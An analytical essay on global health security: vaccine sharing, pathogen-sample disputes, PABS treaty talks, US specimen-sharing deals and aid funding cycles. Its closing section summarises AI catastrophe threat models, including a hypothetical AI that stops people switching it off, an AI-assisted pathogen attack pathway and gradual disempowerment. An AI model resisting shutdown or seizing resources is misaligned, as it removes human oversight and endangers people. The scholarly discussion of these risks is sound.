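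The duty to citizens also has limits. In May 2021 the United States began vaccinating children aged 12 to 15, who were at very low risk, while many health workers in Africa were still waiting for a first dose. That year, a group led by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel proposed that governments could keep enough vaccine to bring deaths down to the level of a bad influenza season, and should then release the rest. This is probably the most workable compromise. Moore and colleagues' results suggest that it could keep much of the benefit of full sharing, since the people at greatest risk in rich countries would still have been vaccinated first.

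Campaigners often preferred to argue that sharing was in everyone's interest, because variants that arose anywhere would spread everywhere. *How enlightened self-interest guided global vaccine sharing benefits all* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explores this kind of incentive using a model of vaccination and international travel. But in Moore and colleagues' simulations, rich countries as a group were better off sharing only if they accepted longer restrictions. A finance minister could reasonably conclude that sharing early would lead to more deaths at home, at least in the short term. Promising rich countries a benefit they might not see is less honest than saying that sharing would have saved more lives overall but required some sacrifice from them.

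Cooper and colleagues recommend that the next scheme assume rich countries will serve themselves first, and focus on countries that cannot buy their own vaccines. They want it to have money available as soon as an outbreak begins, so it can sign contracts as early as rich countries do, and to insist that manufacturers disclose the order in which they supply customers. Governments have since tried to agree on some of the sharing in advance through the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that WHO's members adopted in May 2025.

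## Whose diseases count in global health security

From 2007, officials in Indonesia, Brazil and India voiced distrust of *global health security*, the policy field that treats the international spread of disease as a security problem. They suspected that governments and agencies in this field concentrate on infections that might reach rich countries, and on the surveillance that would catch them early, while giving less attention to the main causes of death in poor countries and the clinics that could prevent many of those deaths. The scramble for COVID-19 vaccines confirmed this suspicion.

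Rushton (2011), in *Global Health Security*, asked whose security the field protects and from what threats. He found more agreement about the threats than critics had supposed. Writers on health security worried about fast-moving infections, biological weapons, and epidemics severe enough to destabilise a state, with HIV/AIDS as the usual example. Of the ten leading causes of death worldwide, officials widely treated only HIV/AIDS as a security issue. They hardly ever described diarrhoea, tobacco or road accidents in those terms.

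Rushton and Colin McInnes have argued that a disease's place on the security agenda depends more on its novelty, speed and ability to cross borders than on its death toll. SARS killed fewer than a thousand people and led to new binding rules on outbreaks within two years. Diarrhoeal diseases kill more than a million people a year, but governments have never negotiated similar rules for them.

Rushton argued that global health security protects states, and in practice mainly Western ones. The 2005 International Health Regulations require a country to tell WHO about an outbreak that is serious and unexpected, or likely to spread abroad, but not about a familiar disease that kills steadily at home. He thought the diplomats who met in 1851 to keep cholera out of their countries would have recognised the purpose of the 2005 rules. He did not object to containing outbreaks, and said people in the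 West had as much right to protection as anyone else, but he wanted governments to be open about who benefits most and who pays.

### What the deaths and the money show

WHO estimates that the leading cause of death in low-income countries in 2019 was complications around birth, followed by pneumonia and similar infections, heart disease and stroke. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year worldwide and malaria about 600,000. H5N1 bird flu, which frightened rich governments in the mid-2000s, has killed about 500 people in more than twenty years.

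The American response to H5N1 is good evidence for the charge. Congress authorised over $6 billion for pandemic preparedness, after previously authorising between $50 million and $100 million a year for influenza. Wealthier countries also pledged more than $2 billion to help poorer ones prepare. Governments were paying for protection against a pandemic that might have killed millions, so the deaths so far were not the right measure of the danger. But the poor countries that received this help were already losing hundreds of thousands of children a year to pneumonia and diarrhoea.

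Researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle estimated that pandemic preparedness received about $374 million in 2019, less than 1 per cent of all foreign aid for health. HIV/AIDS received over twenty times as much, mostly for reasons other than security. Heart disease, cancer, diabetes and other noncommunicable diseases received about 2 per cent, although they cause more than a third of deaths in low-income countries. Donors do neglect these diseases, but pandemic preparedness received too little to have crowded them out.

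So the charge is stronger about attention, rules and rich countries' own budgets than about aid. It is also fairly strong about the costs the rules impose. The 2005 Regulations require every state to build laboratories, surveillance systems and border health posts, but created no fund to pay for them. Governments in low-income countries spend roughly $10 per person on health each year. States had until 2012 to meet the requirements, and by 2014 only about a third said they had. In an outbreak, poor countries may also have to cull their farmers' poultry or buy expensive drugs.

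Part of the bias has an innocent explanation. International rules exist to deal with problems that cross borders, and a country can make its roads safer without anyone else's cooperation. But a very poor country cannot easily build a health system without outside help, and officials in the field tended to leave that help to others. Rushton noted that these officials had separated containing outbreaks from providing the clean water and basic health care that prevent many of them.

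### Why Indonesia stopped sending virus samples

By the end of 2007, H5N1 had killed more than 90 people in Indonesia, more than in any other country. For decades, national laboratories had sent influenza samples without payment to a WHO network so that scientists could track how the virus was changing. The network's laboratories prepared strains suitable for vaccines and gave them to manufacturers, which were mostly in rich countries and owed nothing to the country the virus came from.

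Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia would have to buy the vaccine at a commercial price and might not get any once a pandemic began. Around the start of 2007, she stopped sending samples to WHO's laboratories. Indonesia claimed sovereignty over viruses found on its territory and cited the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that recognises states' rights over their genetic resources. WHO's 2005 guidance had also said that its laboratories would ask permission before passing viruses outside the network.

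Richard Holbrooke, who had put AIDS on the Security Council's agenda, attacked this position in the Washington Post in 2008 with the journalist Laurie Garrett. They argued that claims of sovereignty over viruses put the whole world at risk. The objection was serious, because without samples scientists cannot tell whether a virus is adapting to humans, and Indonesians would have been among the first to die if the virus had adapted. Supari weakened her case by suggesting that the United States might use the samples to make biological weapons. But her main complaint was accurate. The Regulations require states to report outbreaks but do not mention virus samples, so the old system had relied on goodwill.

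The dispute also turned several governments against the security label. At talks on virus sharing in November 2007, the European Union proposed including "global health security" in the closing statement, but negotiators dropped the phrase after Indonesia, India, Brazil and Thailand objected. Writing in 2008, William Aldis blamed the lack of an agreed definition. Rushton thought the objectors understood the phrase and disliked what it implied about costs and benefits. Rushton's explanation is more convincing, since Brazil complained that the term was unclear while Indonesia was withholding viruses over the price of vaccines.

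### The exchange of samples for benefits

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Countries agreed to share influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic, and in return WHO signs a binding contract with any company that receives them. A vaccine manufacturer must choose at least two commitments from a list that includes giving WHO about 10 per cent of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic, reserving a similar share for WHO at an affordable price, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use WHO's network also pay a total of about $28 million a year, half of the network's estimated running costs in 2010. WHO spends most of this on laboratories and surveillance in countries that need them, and keeps the rest for an emergency.

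By the end of the 2010s, WHO had contracts for more than 400 million doses of vaccine for a future influenza pandemic. In 2009 it had none and relied on donations, most of which arrived late. The contracts are the framework's main achievement because they commit companies to supply vaccine before an emergency begins and their own governments claim the output. But there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009, so nobody knows whether a government would let a factory on its territory honour such a contract. India's halt to COVID-19 vaccine exports in 2021 is a reason to doubt it.

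The framework covers only influenza, so it did nothing for poor countries during COVID-19. It depends on companies needing a physical sample, but manufacturers can now often start from a genetic sequence that scientists have posted online, as the makers of the first COVID-19 vaccines did. It also did not stop countries from withholding samples. In 2018 the New York Times reported that China had held back samples of H7N9, another dangerous bird flu, from American laboratories for over a year.

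### Scoring countries on their readiness

In February 2014 the United States launched the Global Health Security Agenda with more than two dozen other governments, WHO, and the international agencies for food and animal health. It was meant to speed up work that most states had failed to finish under the Regulations. Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak to WHO the following month. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were not among the Agenda's founding members. After the epidemic exposed the gap, the United States promised $1 billion over five years to 17 countries, including those three.

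The Agenda's members divided the work into eleven areas, including laboratories, immunisation, surveillance and emergency operations centres. Several of these also serve patients with ordinary diseases, so the Agenda is a poor example of those diseases being neglected. Indonesia joined at the start and chaired the steering group in 2016, so its earlier quarrel had been over terms. It was willing to cooperate under the security label once it had a say in how the work was done.

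WHO and the Agenda's members developed a scoring method called the Joint External Evaluation. A government volunteers for the evaluation and starts by assessing itself. Outside experts then visit, and they and the government agree on scores for dozens of capacities, from 1 for no capacity to 5 for capacity the country can sustain. WHO publishes the results.

The better-known ranking, the Global Health Security Index, comes from private organisations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it in October 2019 with the Economist's research arm. They used public information to give each of 195 countries a score out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. In February 2020 President Trump held up the ranking at a press conference as proof that America was ready.

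Both countries then reported more than 3,000 COVID-19 deaths per million people. Thailand, ranked sixth, South Korea, ranked ninth, and Vietnam, ranked fiftieth, each reported fewer than 1,000, although Vietnam probably missed many deaths. In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, a research group, compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or death rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

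Comparing raw death rates is unfair to high scorers, though, because rich countries have older populations and record deaths more completely. Some of the people who had worked on the index later helped compare it with excess deaths, adjusted for age, and found that higher scorers did better on average, with the United States as a clear exception. They had an interest in that result, but the adjustments were reasonable. The scores probably measure something useful about laboratories and staff, but not whether leaders will use those resources or whether the public will cooperate. An index of countries' readiness for AI emergencies could easily have the same gap.

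### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

After COVID-19, developing countries wanted something like the influenza framework for every dangerous pathogen. Article 12 of the 2025 Pandemic Agreement sets out a pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system. Countries would quickly share samples and sequences of pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it donated. A scheme like COVAX would then have a claim on supplies before rich governments had finished buying.

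Negotiators left the details to an annex, and governments cannot sign the Agreement until they have adopted that annex. The article promises to put access and benefits on an "equal footing", but governments disagree about what that requires. Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reports that developed countries pressed for rapid sharing, in some versions with anonymous users, and resisted making those users sign enforceable contracts with WHO. Developing countries replied that they would be handing over their data with no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines. Indonesia made essentially the same objection in 2007, before the influenza contracts set a precedent.

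The World Health Assembly, where WHO's members vote, missed its deadline in May 2026 and gave the negotiators another year. Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026), a report for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, describes the two models under negotiation that July, one from the African states and one from the European Union. Both include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, existing sequence databases, and legally binding contracts. They differ on where samples and data should be held, on what terms laboratories may pass them on, and when companies' obligations begin. The negotiators also disagree over whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, which WHO would then have to negotiate with each manufacturer. More than 80 states had already submitted draft contracts in December 2025, presumably because they expected WHO to have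 less bargaining power if it had to negotiate with each company during a pandemic.

*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the negotiators have also considered leaving influenza viruses out of the new system. That would make sense if the 2011 framework stayed in force.

In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) doubts the whole design. He runs Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns for access to medicines, so he shares the developing countries' aim. He argues that controlling samples gives a country little leverage, because companies can get the same pathogen elsewhere, and that restrictions on data slow vaccine development. He would impose the duty to share when a product is authorised and sold, so that nobody would have to prove which sample or sequence a company had used.

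Love is probably right about leverage. Indonesia was in an unusually strong position in 2007 because it had more of the new human cases than any other country, whereas Omicron spread to dozens of countries within weeks. But his alternative depends on the governments with the largest markets, since a manufacturer can ignore a condition that only a small country imposes. Most of these governments have resisted binding contracts, and it is hard to see why they would accept a stricter duty in their own law.

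The ninth round of talks ended in Geneva on 13 November 2026 without an agreed text. The Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, said negotiators had made significant progress on access and benefits, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments repeated that they aim to finish by May 2027, and they have planned three more rounds before then.

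### Samples in exchange for aid

The United States, which has left WHO, is seeking the same samples through separate deals with individual countries. These deals accompany the State Department's new five-year health agreements. *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that 35 countries had signed by September 2026.

The U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025) would require governments to supply samples and sequences within five days of detecting a pathogen with epidemic potential. This obligation would last 25 years, five times as long as the health funding. If a country failed to share, Washington could change its aid or end the wider health agreement. Health Policy Watch's *US Africa Bilateral Deals Steam Ahead* quotes a clause under which no multilateral arrangement may "prejudice" compliance, so a country that signed the agreement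 and later joined the PABS system could have to put its obligations to Washington first.

The model agreement may not match what every government signed. Human Rights Watch's *US Global Health Aid Tied to Harmful Conditions* (2026) found that the health agreements with Rwanda, Ethiopia, Uganda, Nigeria and Mozambique make specimen sharing a condition of continued funding, but the terms were not public. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, later compared seven specimen agreements and found that they kept most of the model's wording. Some countries had won better terms than others on credit in scientific publications and on the right to know when the US government passes data to private companies. Kenya's government said it had signed no such agreement and would share data only on request and with its regulators' approval, according to Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak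 data in new bilateral deal*.

Zimbabwe rejected the offer. allAfrica's *Trump's African Health Strategy Falters* reported that its government spokesman, Nick Mangwana, objected that the country would provide the raw materials for science without any assurance of getting the resulting vaccines. Ghana and Namibia also refused, and Cullinan says American demands for sensitive health data were the main obstacle. Zambia held out for most of a year, at first because of a demand for access to its copper and cobalt, and signed in October 2026.

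In *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs*, Syam and Munoz Tellez (2025) of the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argue that the terms would leave African countries more vulnerable in the next pandemic. That conclusion depends on how much the PABS system eventually delivers, but a narrower complaint about the exchange itself is harder to rebut. Under the influenza framework, a country that shares a virus gains a claim on future vaccines, whereas under the American model it keeps the aid it already receives. It may need that aid to treat people with HIV, so it has little freedom to refuse.

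### The argument from self-interest

The main defence of global health security is that donors pay more readily to protect themselves than to help strangers. Christian Enemark, quoted in E-International Relations, wrote that the security label "promises to attract greater political resources and attention" for particular infectious diseases. Sara Davies, cited by Rushton, found that global health had made little progress without appeals to the interests of states and of rich countries. Rushton accepts this as a description of what has happened. The main alternative, *human security*, aims to protect individuals and includes every cause of illness, but it had little effect on policy and had faded by 2011.

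The earlier cases partly support Davies. Cameron's fear for Britain helped turn a plan for about 50 Ebola beds into a promise to support 700. But PEPFAR, the largest health programme of all, came mainly from compassion and domestic politics, so self-interest is not donors' only motive. When donors do act from self-interest, they pay only for what they fear. The American government promised money for outbreak surveillance in Sierra Leone but had no comparable fear of deaths in childbirth there.

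Defenders make a stronger case when they say that surveillance protects poor countries too. Most deaths in an outbreak usually occur where it starts. The West African Ebola epidemic killed only a handful of people outside Africa, so an early warning would have helped Liberians far more than Americans. When an infected traveller brought the virus to Lagos in July 2014, Nigerian officials used staff and an emergency centre from their polio programme to trace his contacts. Nigeria had 20 cases and 8 deaths. The polio network existed because donors had paid for years to vaccinate Nigerian children, and it was ready when a more widely feared disease arrived.

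The new American deals test the argument from self-interest, because the State Department is open about its motive. In a press release on agreements with Ethiopia, Botswana, Madagascar and Sierra Leone, reproduced in allAfrica's *Advancing the America First Global Health Strategy*, it promised results "for the American people". It also listed money for malaria, tuberculosis, HIV and mothers' health as well as outbreak detection. The Sierra Leone agreement aims to cut malaria deaths by 75 per cent by 2030. So a government that puts its own citizens first can still fund work against the diseases that kill Africans. But the countries that had signed by March 2026 were due to receive on average 40 per cent less than in the previous five years.

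## Why emergency money fades, and what has lasted

The shrinking sums in the new American agreements are part of a wider fall in health aid. People who work on epidemics expect money to rise and fall with fear, a pattern they call *panic and neglect*. The World Bank's *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017) found that investment in preparedness was still "woefully inadequate" after several epidemics since 2000. Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, said much the same in Oxford, according to Devex's *Pandemic response a cycle of panic and neglect, says World Bank president*. Deudney had predicted a similar cycle for environmental alarms.

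The cycle starts when an outbreak frightens people in rich countries. Legislatures can then approve large sums outside the normal budget, as Congress did in December 2014 when it provided about $5.4 billion for Ebola. Then cases fall and, according to the World Bank's blog, attention shifts to new crises. When the Zika virus spread through the Americas in early 2016, the Obama administration asked Congress for $1.9 billion. Congress hesitated, so the White House moved $589 million to Zika, most of it left over from Ebola. After Ebola, the World Bank had also created a fund to pay out quickly in the next pandemic, but Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, said support for it had collapsed to two donors.

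Few people defend preparedness money in a quiet year. Patients will object if a hospital closes, but most of the people a surveillance laboratory protects don't know they were in danger. Political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although each dollar of it saved about $15 in later damage. They studied natural disasters, but politicians probably face the same incentive with epidemics. Cost is a poor explanation for the neglect. *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) puts investment in preparedness at around $10 billion a year and the losses from pandemics in the trillions.

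### What the figures show

Donors gave poorer countries $0.18 billion in 2013 to prepare for epidemics and respond to them. This funding rose to $1.01 billion in 2015, during the Ebola epidemic, then fell by more than half to $0.48 billion by 2017, still well above its level before Ebola. These estimates come from earlier research cited in *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Micah, Bhangdia and colleagues, 2023).

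COVID-19 produced a far larger surge in funding, nearly all of it for the emergency itself. In 2020 and 2021, donors gave $37.8 billion for the health response in poorer countries and $1.8 billion for preparedness. A panel advising the G20, a group of large economies, had recommended an extra $15 billion a year for preparedness, about eight times what donors gave for it in those two years combined.

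Total health aid barely changed between 2011 and 2019, peaked at $80.3 billion in 2021 and fell to $49.6 billion in 2024, according to *Tracking development assistance for health, 1990–2030* (Apeagyei, Bisignano and colleagues, 2025). *Global Health's Evolution and Search for Identity* puts the 2021 total at about $46 billion without the COVID-19 money, so most of the drop by 2024 came from emergency money running out.

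The cuts since then have a different cause. Health aid fell by 12 per cent in 2025, to its lowest level since 2012, and by about another 5 per cent in 2026, according to preliminary estimates in Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026). These cuts reached HIV and malaria programmes that donors had funded through many quiet years. Britain made the largest cut in 2026, 37 per cent, after deciding on security grounds to move money from aid to defence.

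The fall in 2025 was smaller than the 22 per cent Apeagyei and colleagues had forecast. They based their forecast on the Trump administration's proposed budget and warned that Congress might change it. It probably mattered that some of this money had defenders in Congress.

Government-to-government health aid has fallen much faster than the total, which also includes money from foundations and development banks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, projects in *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026) that this aid will fall by 29 to 46 per cent between 2024 and 2026. That would leave it 63 per cent below its 2022 peak. Low-income countries are especially exposed because almost 80 per cent of what they spend on pandemic preparedness and response comes from abroad.

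There is some evidence that preparedness money does not come and go. *Follow the money* (Robertson, Graeden and colleagues, 2024) tracked more than $165 billion that donors paid out for health security between 2016 and 2022. It found that payments were fairly steady and that donors divided them among regions and tasks much as they had before COVID-19. The surge was in response money, with $65 billion of it going to COVID-19. But the count is very broad, and nearly half of it paid for work such as HIV programmes, nutrition and livestock care. It also starts in 2016, after the Ebola peak. The two sets of figures are compatible if ordinary health aid is steady and the small part meant specifically for outbreaks is not.

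During the Ebola epidemic of 2026, panic and neglect happened at the same time. WHO declared an emergency on 17 May over an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda, caused by a species of the virus that has no vaccine. The United States committed $500 million to the response and the European Union pledged €493 million for the region, according to Zawya's *Spending cuts by G7 test the viability of cooperation* (2026). But the OECD projected that health aid to the two countries would fall by about half.

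### The Pandemic Fund

Governments created the Pandemic Fund in 2022 to pay for preparedness between emergencies. The fund, hosted by the World Bank, gives poorer countries grants for laboratories, surveillance and staff. It opened with $1.4 billion in pledges, but campaigners said poorer countries needed $10.5 billion, according to Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*.

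The Pandemic Fund raised $2 billion in its first year and then asked for $2 billion more. By the end of October 2024 it had pledges of $982 million towards the second sum (Ravelo, *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*, 2024). About two-thirds of that was a $667 million pledge from the United States, and The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) described the Fund's viability as uncertain if that pledge did not arrive.

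By March 2026 donors had committed nearly $3 billion in all to the Pandemic Fund, which had awarded $1.4 billion in grants (Pandemic Fund, *Strengthening Global Health Security*, 2026). The World Bank and WHO have estimated that a global system of preparedness and response needs $31.1 billion a year (cited in Duran Fernandez, *Financing for pandemic preparedness*, 2024). Everything donors have committed since 2022 is less than a tenth of one year's need. The Fund describes its portfolio as worth $11.5 billion, but $10.1 billion of that comes from other agencies and the countries themselves, which might have spent some of it anyway.

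The grants do seem to help. The Fund reports that countries met its targets for detecting, reporting and responding quickly in 52 per cent of the outbreaks it tracked, up from 14 per cent a year earlier. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it is the Fund's own count from a small number of outbreaks.

Emergencies also drain the Fund. When Ebola broke out in 2026, the Fund's board released up to $220.6 million, according to allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026). Up to $175.7 million of this came from existing projects in Congo and eight other countries at risk. It was sensible to use money already in the right places, but countries such as Zambia and Kenya may now have less for the preparation they had planned.

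### The American withdrawal from WHO

In July 2020, President Trump gave notice that the United States would leave WHO. President Biden cancelled the notice on taking office. Trump gave notice again on 20 January 2025, citing WHO's handling of COVID-19 and the size of American payments. A 1948 act of Congress requires the United States to wait a year before leaving and to pay what it owes for the current year. When the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, it still owed roughly $260 million.

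The United States had been WHO's largest donor, giving about $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023. WHO proposed cutting its core budget for 2026 and 2027 by 14 per cent (The Jakarta Post, *Global health financing needs a reset*, 2026) and planned to lose about a quarter of its staff. In May 2025 the remaining members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20 per cent, which replaced part of the lost funding and made WHO somewhat less dependent on donations.

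Nobody has measured how much the US withdrawal from the WHO has slowed the detection of outbreaks, and its effect would be hard to separate from that of the other cuts. American scientists had worked closely with WHO staff until January 2025, when the administration told the CDC to stop. The cycle of panic and neglect explains little of this. The United States was still willing to spend heavily on Ebola in 2026, but it had left the WHO, which watches for outbreaks between emergencies, partly out of anger at its handling of the last one.

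### Why some programmes outlasted the fear

The arrangements that lasted share a few features, one of which is a legal duty. The International Health Regulations still bind nearly every country more than twenty years after SARS, because a government has to take a deliberate step to leave them. But a state can stay bound by the Regulations without meeting their requirements, and many never built the required laboratories.

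A standing source of money helps too. Apeagyei and colleagues expected the World Bank's health funding to hold almost steady through the cuts, at about $3.8 billion, because much of it comes from loan repayments and old commitments. Regional development banks increased their health funding by about a third in 2026. But much of this money is lent, and in *Development Banks To Become 'Major Funding Source' As Aid Recedes* (Sassmannshausen 2026), campaigners warn that countries may be replacing grants with debt on terms that the banks and governments have mostly not published.

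Officials can count the results of treatment programmes, and patients notice if the money stops. Someone who loses access to HIV drugs falls ill, and doctors, churches and patient groups tell legislators. That probably explains much of why PEPFAR survived. *Financing the transition* reports that in 2025 the United States dissolved its aid agency, USAID, and cancelled about four in five of some 770 global health awards. Yet in November it pledged $4.6 billion to the Global Fund, down from $6 billion (Health Policy Watch, *Global Fund Raises $11.4 Billion, Including $4.6 Billion From United States*, 2025). The Global Fund ended the round with $12.64 billion of the $18 billion it wanted (Global Fund, 2026).

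Putting a permanent civilian agency in charge may also help. PEPFAR had its own office in the State Department, while UNMEER, which the UN created for a single epidemic, closed within a year. The evidence for this is thinner, because USAID, a civilian agency more than sixty years old, disappeared in months.

Some equipment and buildings outlast the programmes that paid for them. After the West African epidemic, the World Bank started a regional disease surveillance project, which it later extended to Congo. The project helped establish a laboratory in eastern Congo that became the central testing site for the 2026 outbreak, according to the World Bank's *Response to Ebola Outbreak in Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) and Uganda*. The laboratory still needed new money for equipment.

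### The five cases side by side

Each case in the table starts when the security argument reached an international forum. The last row describes the position about five years later, which is 2012 for climate change, 2005 for HIV/AIDS, 2008 for SARS, 2019 for Ebola and 2025 for COVID-19.

| | Climate change | HIV/AIDS | SARS | Ebola, West Africa | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of onset | Decades | Years | Weeks | Months | Weeks |
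| Remedy | Known, but costly and slow | Drugs, soon much cheaper | Isolation and quarantine | Isolation and safe burial; vaccine came late | Vaccines within a year |
| Who led | Britain, Germany, small islands | United States, UNAIDS | WHO | United States, Britain, MSF | National governments |
| Could rivals cooperate? | Not in the Security Council | Yes | Yes, after early concealment | Yes | Very little |
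| Did donors feel exposed? | Only distantly | Slightly | Yes | Somewhat | Severely |
| What remained | Military planning | PEPFAR, the Global Fund, peacekeeper training | Binding rules on outbreaks | A vaccine, some laboratories, less money | The Pandemic Fund, amended rules, an unfinished treaty |

Five cases cannot establish causes, because there are more features than cases, several features occur together, and the coding involves judgement. For example, someone who looked at the Paris Agreement instead of the Council would conclude that rivals did cooperate on climate. The comparison also leaves out severity, which affects nearly everything else.

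The table still helps rule out simple explanations. Fear among donors is not necessary for lasting money, since HIV/AIDS frightened them least of the four diseases and left the largest programmes. Fear also doesn't guarantee cooperation, since COVID-19 frightened donors most and they competed for the same vaccine doses. An available remedy seems to help when one country can use it without leaving less for others, as with HIV drugs once Indian companies were making them in bulk. SARS and climate change both lacked a cheap technical remedy, and governments responded with rules or plans but little lasting money.

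### Floyd's test for a just securitization

The Copenhagen School generally prefers ordinary politics, but sometimes emergency measures are the better choice. The political theorist Rita Floyd has adapted the ethics of war to say when they are. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, she explains that there must be a just cause, meaning a real threat to something that deserves protection. The people who raise the alarm must sincerely intend to protect it. The expected good must outweigh the expected harm, and emergency measures must have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

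Officials must aim emergency measures at the threat, choose the least harmful ones that will work, and respect the rights of the people affected. Once the threat is over, they must say so, undo the measures and, where needed, repair the damage.

Floyd's first condition, that the threat be real, departs from the Copenhagen School, which leaves that question aside. *Symposium introduction* acknowledges that some scholars will object to mixing the two approaches. *Security's Mission Creep*, a review in Law & Liberty, also questions her assumption that war and security are exceptional politics, because Clausewitz saw war as a continuation of politics. The objection about real threats matters less to a government than to a theorist, because a cabinet has to decide whether an epidemic is dangerous, even though it may be wrong.

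The British-backed response to Ebola in Sierra Leone in 2014 meets most of Floyd's conditions. The epidemic was killing thousands of people, and civilian agencies had failed to control it for months. Intention is less clear, because British ministers acted partly to protect Britain, where the danger was small, but the people of Sierra Leone benefited most. Posting guards at people's homes is the hardest measure to defend. The emergency arrangements mostly ended with the epidemic, although the army kept some of its new role in public health.

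The travel bans on southern Africa after South Africa reported Omicron in November 2021 do much worse. The threat was real, and governments were entitled to protect their populations. In the first few days a ban was defensible, since nobody knew how severe the variant was. But within about a week, laboratories had found it on several continents, and testing and quarantining all arrivals would have been better targeted and less harmful. The bans imposed large costs on the countries that had given the warning, and no government compensated them. However, Britain lifted its ban within three weeks and the United States within about five, so the bans meet the condition on ending better than the Ebola response does.

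Floyd wants governments to undo emergency measures, such as house guards and flight bans, when an emergency ends, but her conditions allow them to keep funding what they built during it. A laboratory's funding, for example, can move into the regular budget, though this mostly did not happen after Ebola.

In the later *When is securitization morally required*, Floyd argues that governments are obliged to use emergency measures only as a last resort, and only with a just cause, right intention and proportionality. Sierra Leone came close to meeting the last-resort condition in September 2014, after ordinary methods had failed for six months. Climate change is harder to judge. Thirty years of negotiation have not stopped emissions from rising, but governments have left many ordinary measures untried, including higher carbon prices.

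## Does AI risk resemble slow climate change or a sudden pandemic?

Governments closed their borders within weeks of the first alarms about COVID-19, but they have been negotiating over climate change for more than thirty years. The better guide to AI depends partly on whether severe harm would build up slowly or arrive all at once. People who worry about AI disagree about that, and the two patterns overlap more than they seem to.

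*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) uses the term *creeping crisis* for a threat that builds slowly, in different places, and endangers a society's widely shared values or the systems that keep the society running. Smaller events foreshadow it, attention to it rises and falls, and the authorities do too little about it. The idea builds on an older scheme that sorts crises by how quickly they begin and end. The Cuban missile crisis began and ended quickly, while a creeping crisis has no clear start and may continue at a lower level long after its worst phase.

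Climate change is an obvious example of a creeping crisis. Boin and colleagues also count COVID-19 as one, although it shut down whole countries within weeks. Experts had been predicting a pandemic for years, and once the virus was spreading, one government after another watched it reach other countries and did nothing. They say much the same of AIDS, which the Reagan administration began to treat as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985.

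The danger from both climate change and pandemics grows for a long time, but a pandemic reaches a point where hospitals fill up and nobody can ignore it. Climate change has brought fires, floods and heatwaves without forcing a comparable response from governments. For AI, the speed of the technology may therefore matter less than whether some event will force governments to act, and whether they could still do anything useful by then.

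### Sudden and gradual routes to catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates *decisive* from *accumulative* risks. Decisive risks are abrupt, large-scale events that kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The usual example is an AI system far more capable than people that pursues a badly chosen goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined one whose only goal was to make paperclips. It could destroy humanity without malice, because taking people's resources and stopping them from switching it off would both help it make more paperclips.

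An AI-assisted attack would also be sudden. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a pathway in which a developer releases a biological design tool, a malicious person uses it to design and produce a pathogen, and the pathogen's release causes an epidemic. In this case, the comparison with a pandemic is almost literal. Chin's precedent is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the sender had expert knowledge and highly sophisticated equipment, and the worry is that AI will let people carry out such attacks with less of both.

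Accumulative risks come from many smaller harms that weaken a society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where people can no longer tell real news from fake, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. She compares this build-up of harms to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor, but the collapse in her scenario is as sudden as an epidemic.

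Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power to AI without any triggering event. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do because people vote and choose what to buy, and also because institutions depend on them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI systems do most of the work more cheaply, that income shrinks, and companies have less reason to care what ordinary customers want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. If it also has automated police and armies, it need not worry that soldiers will refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue already show some of these effects.

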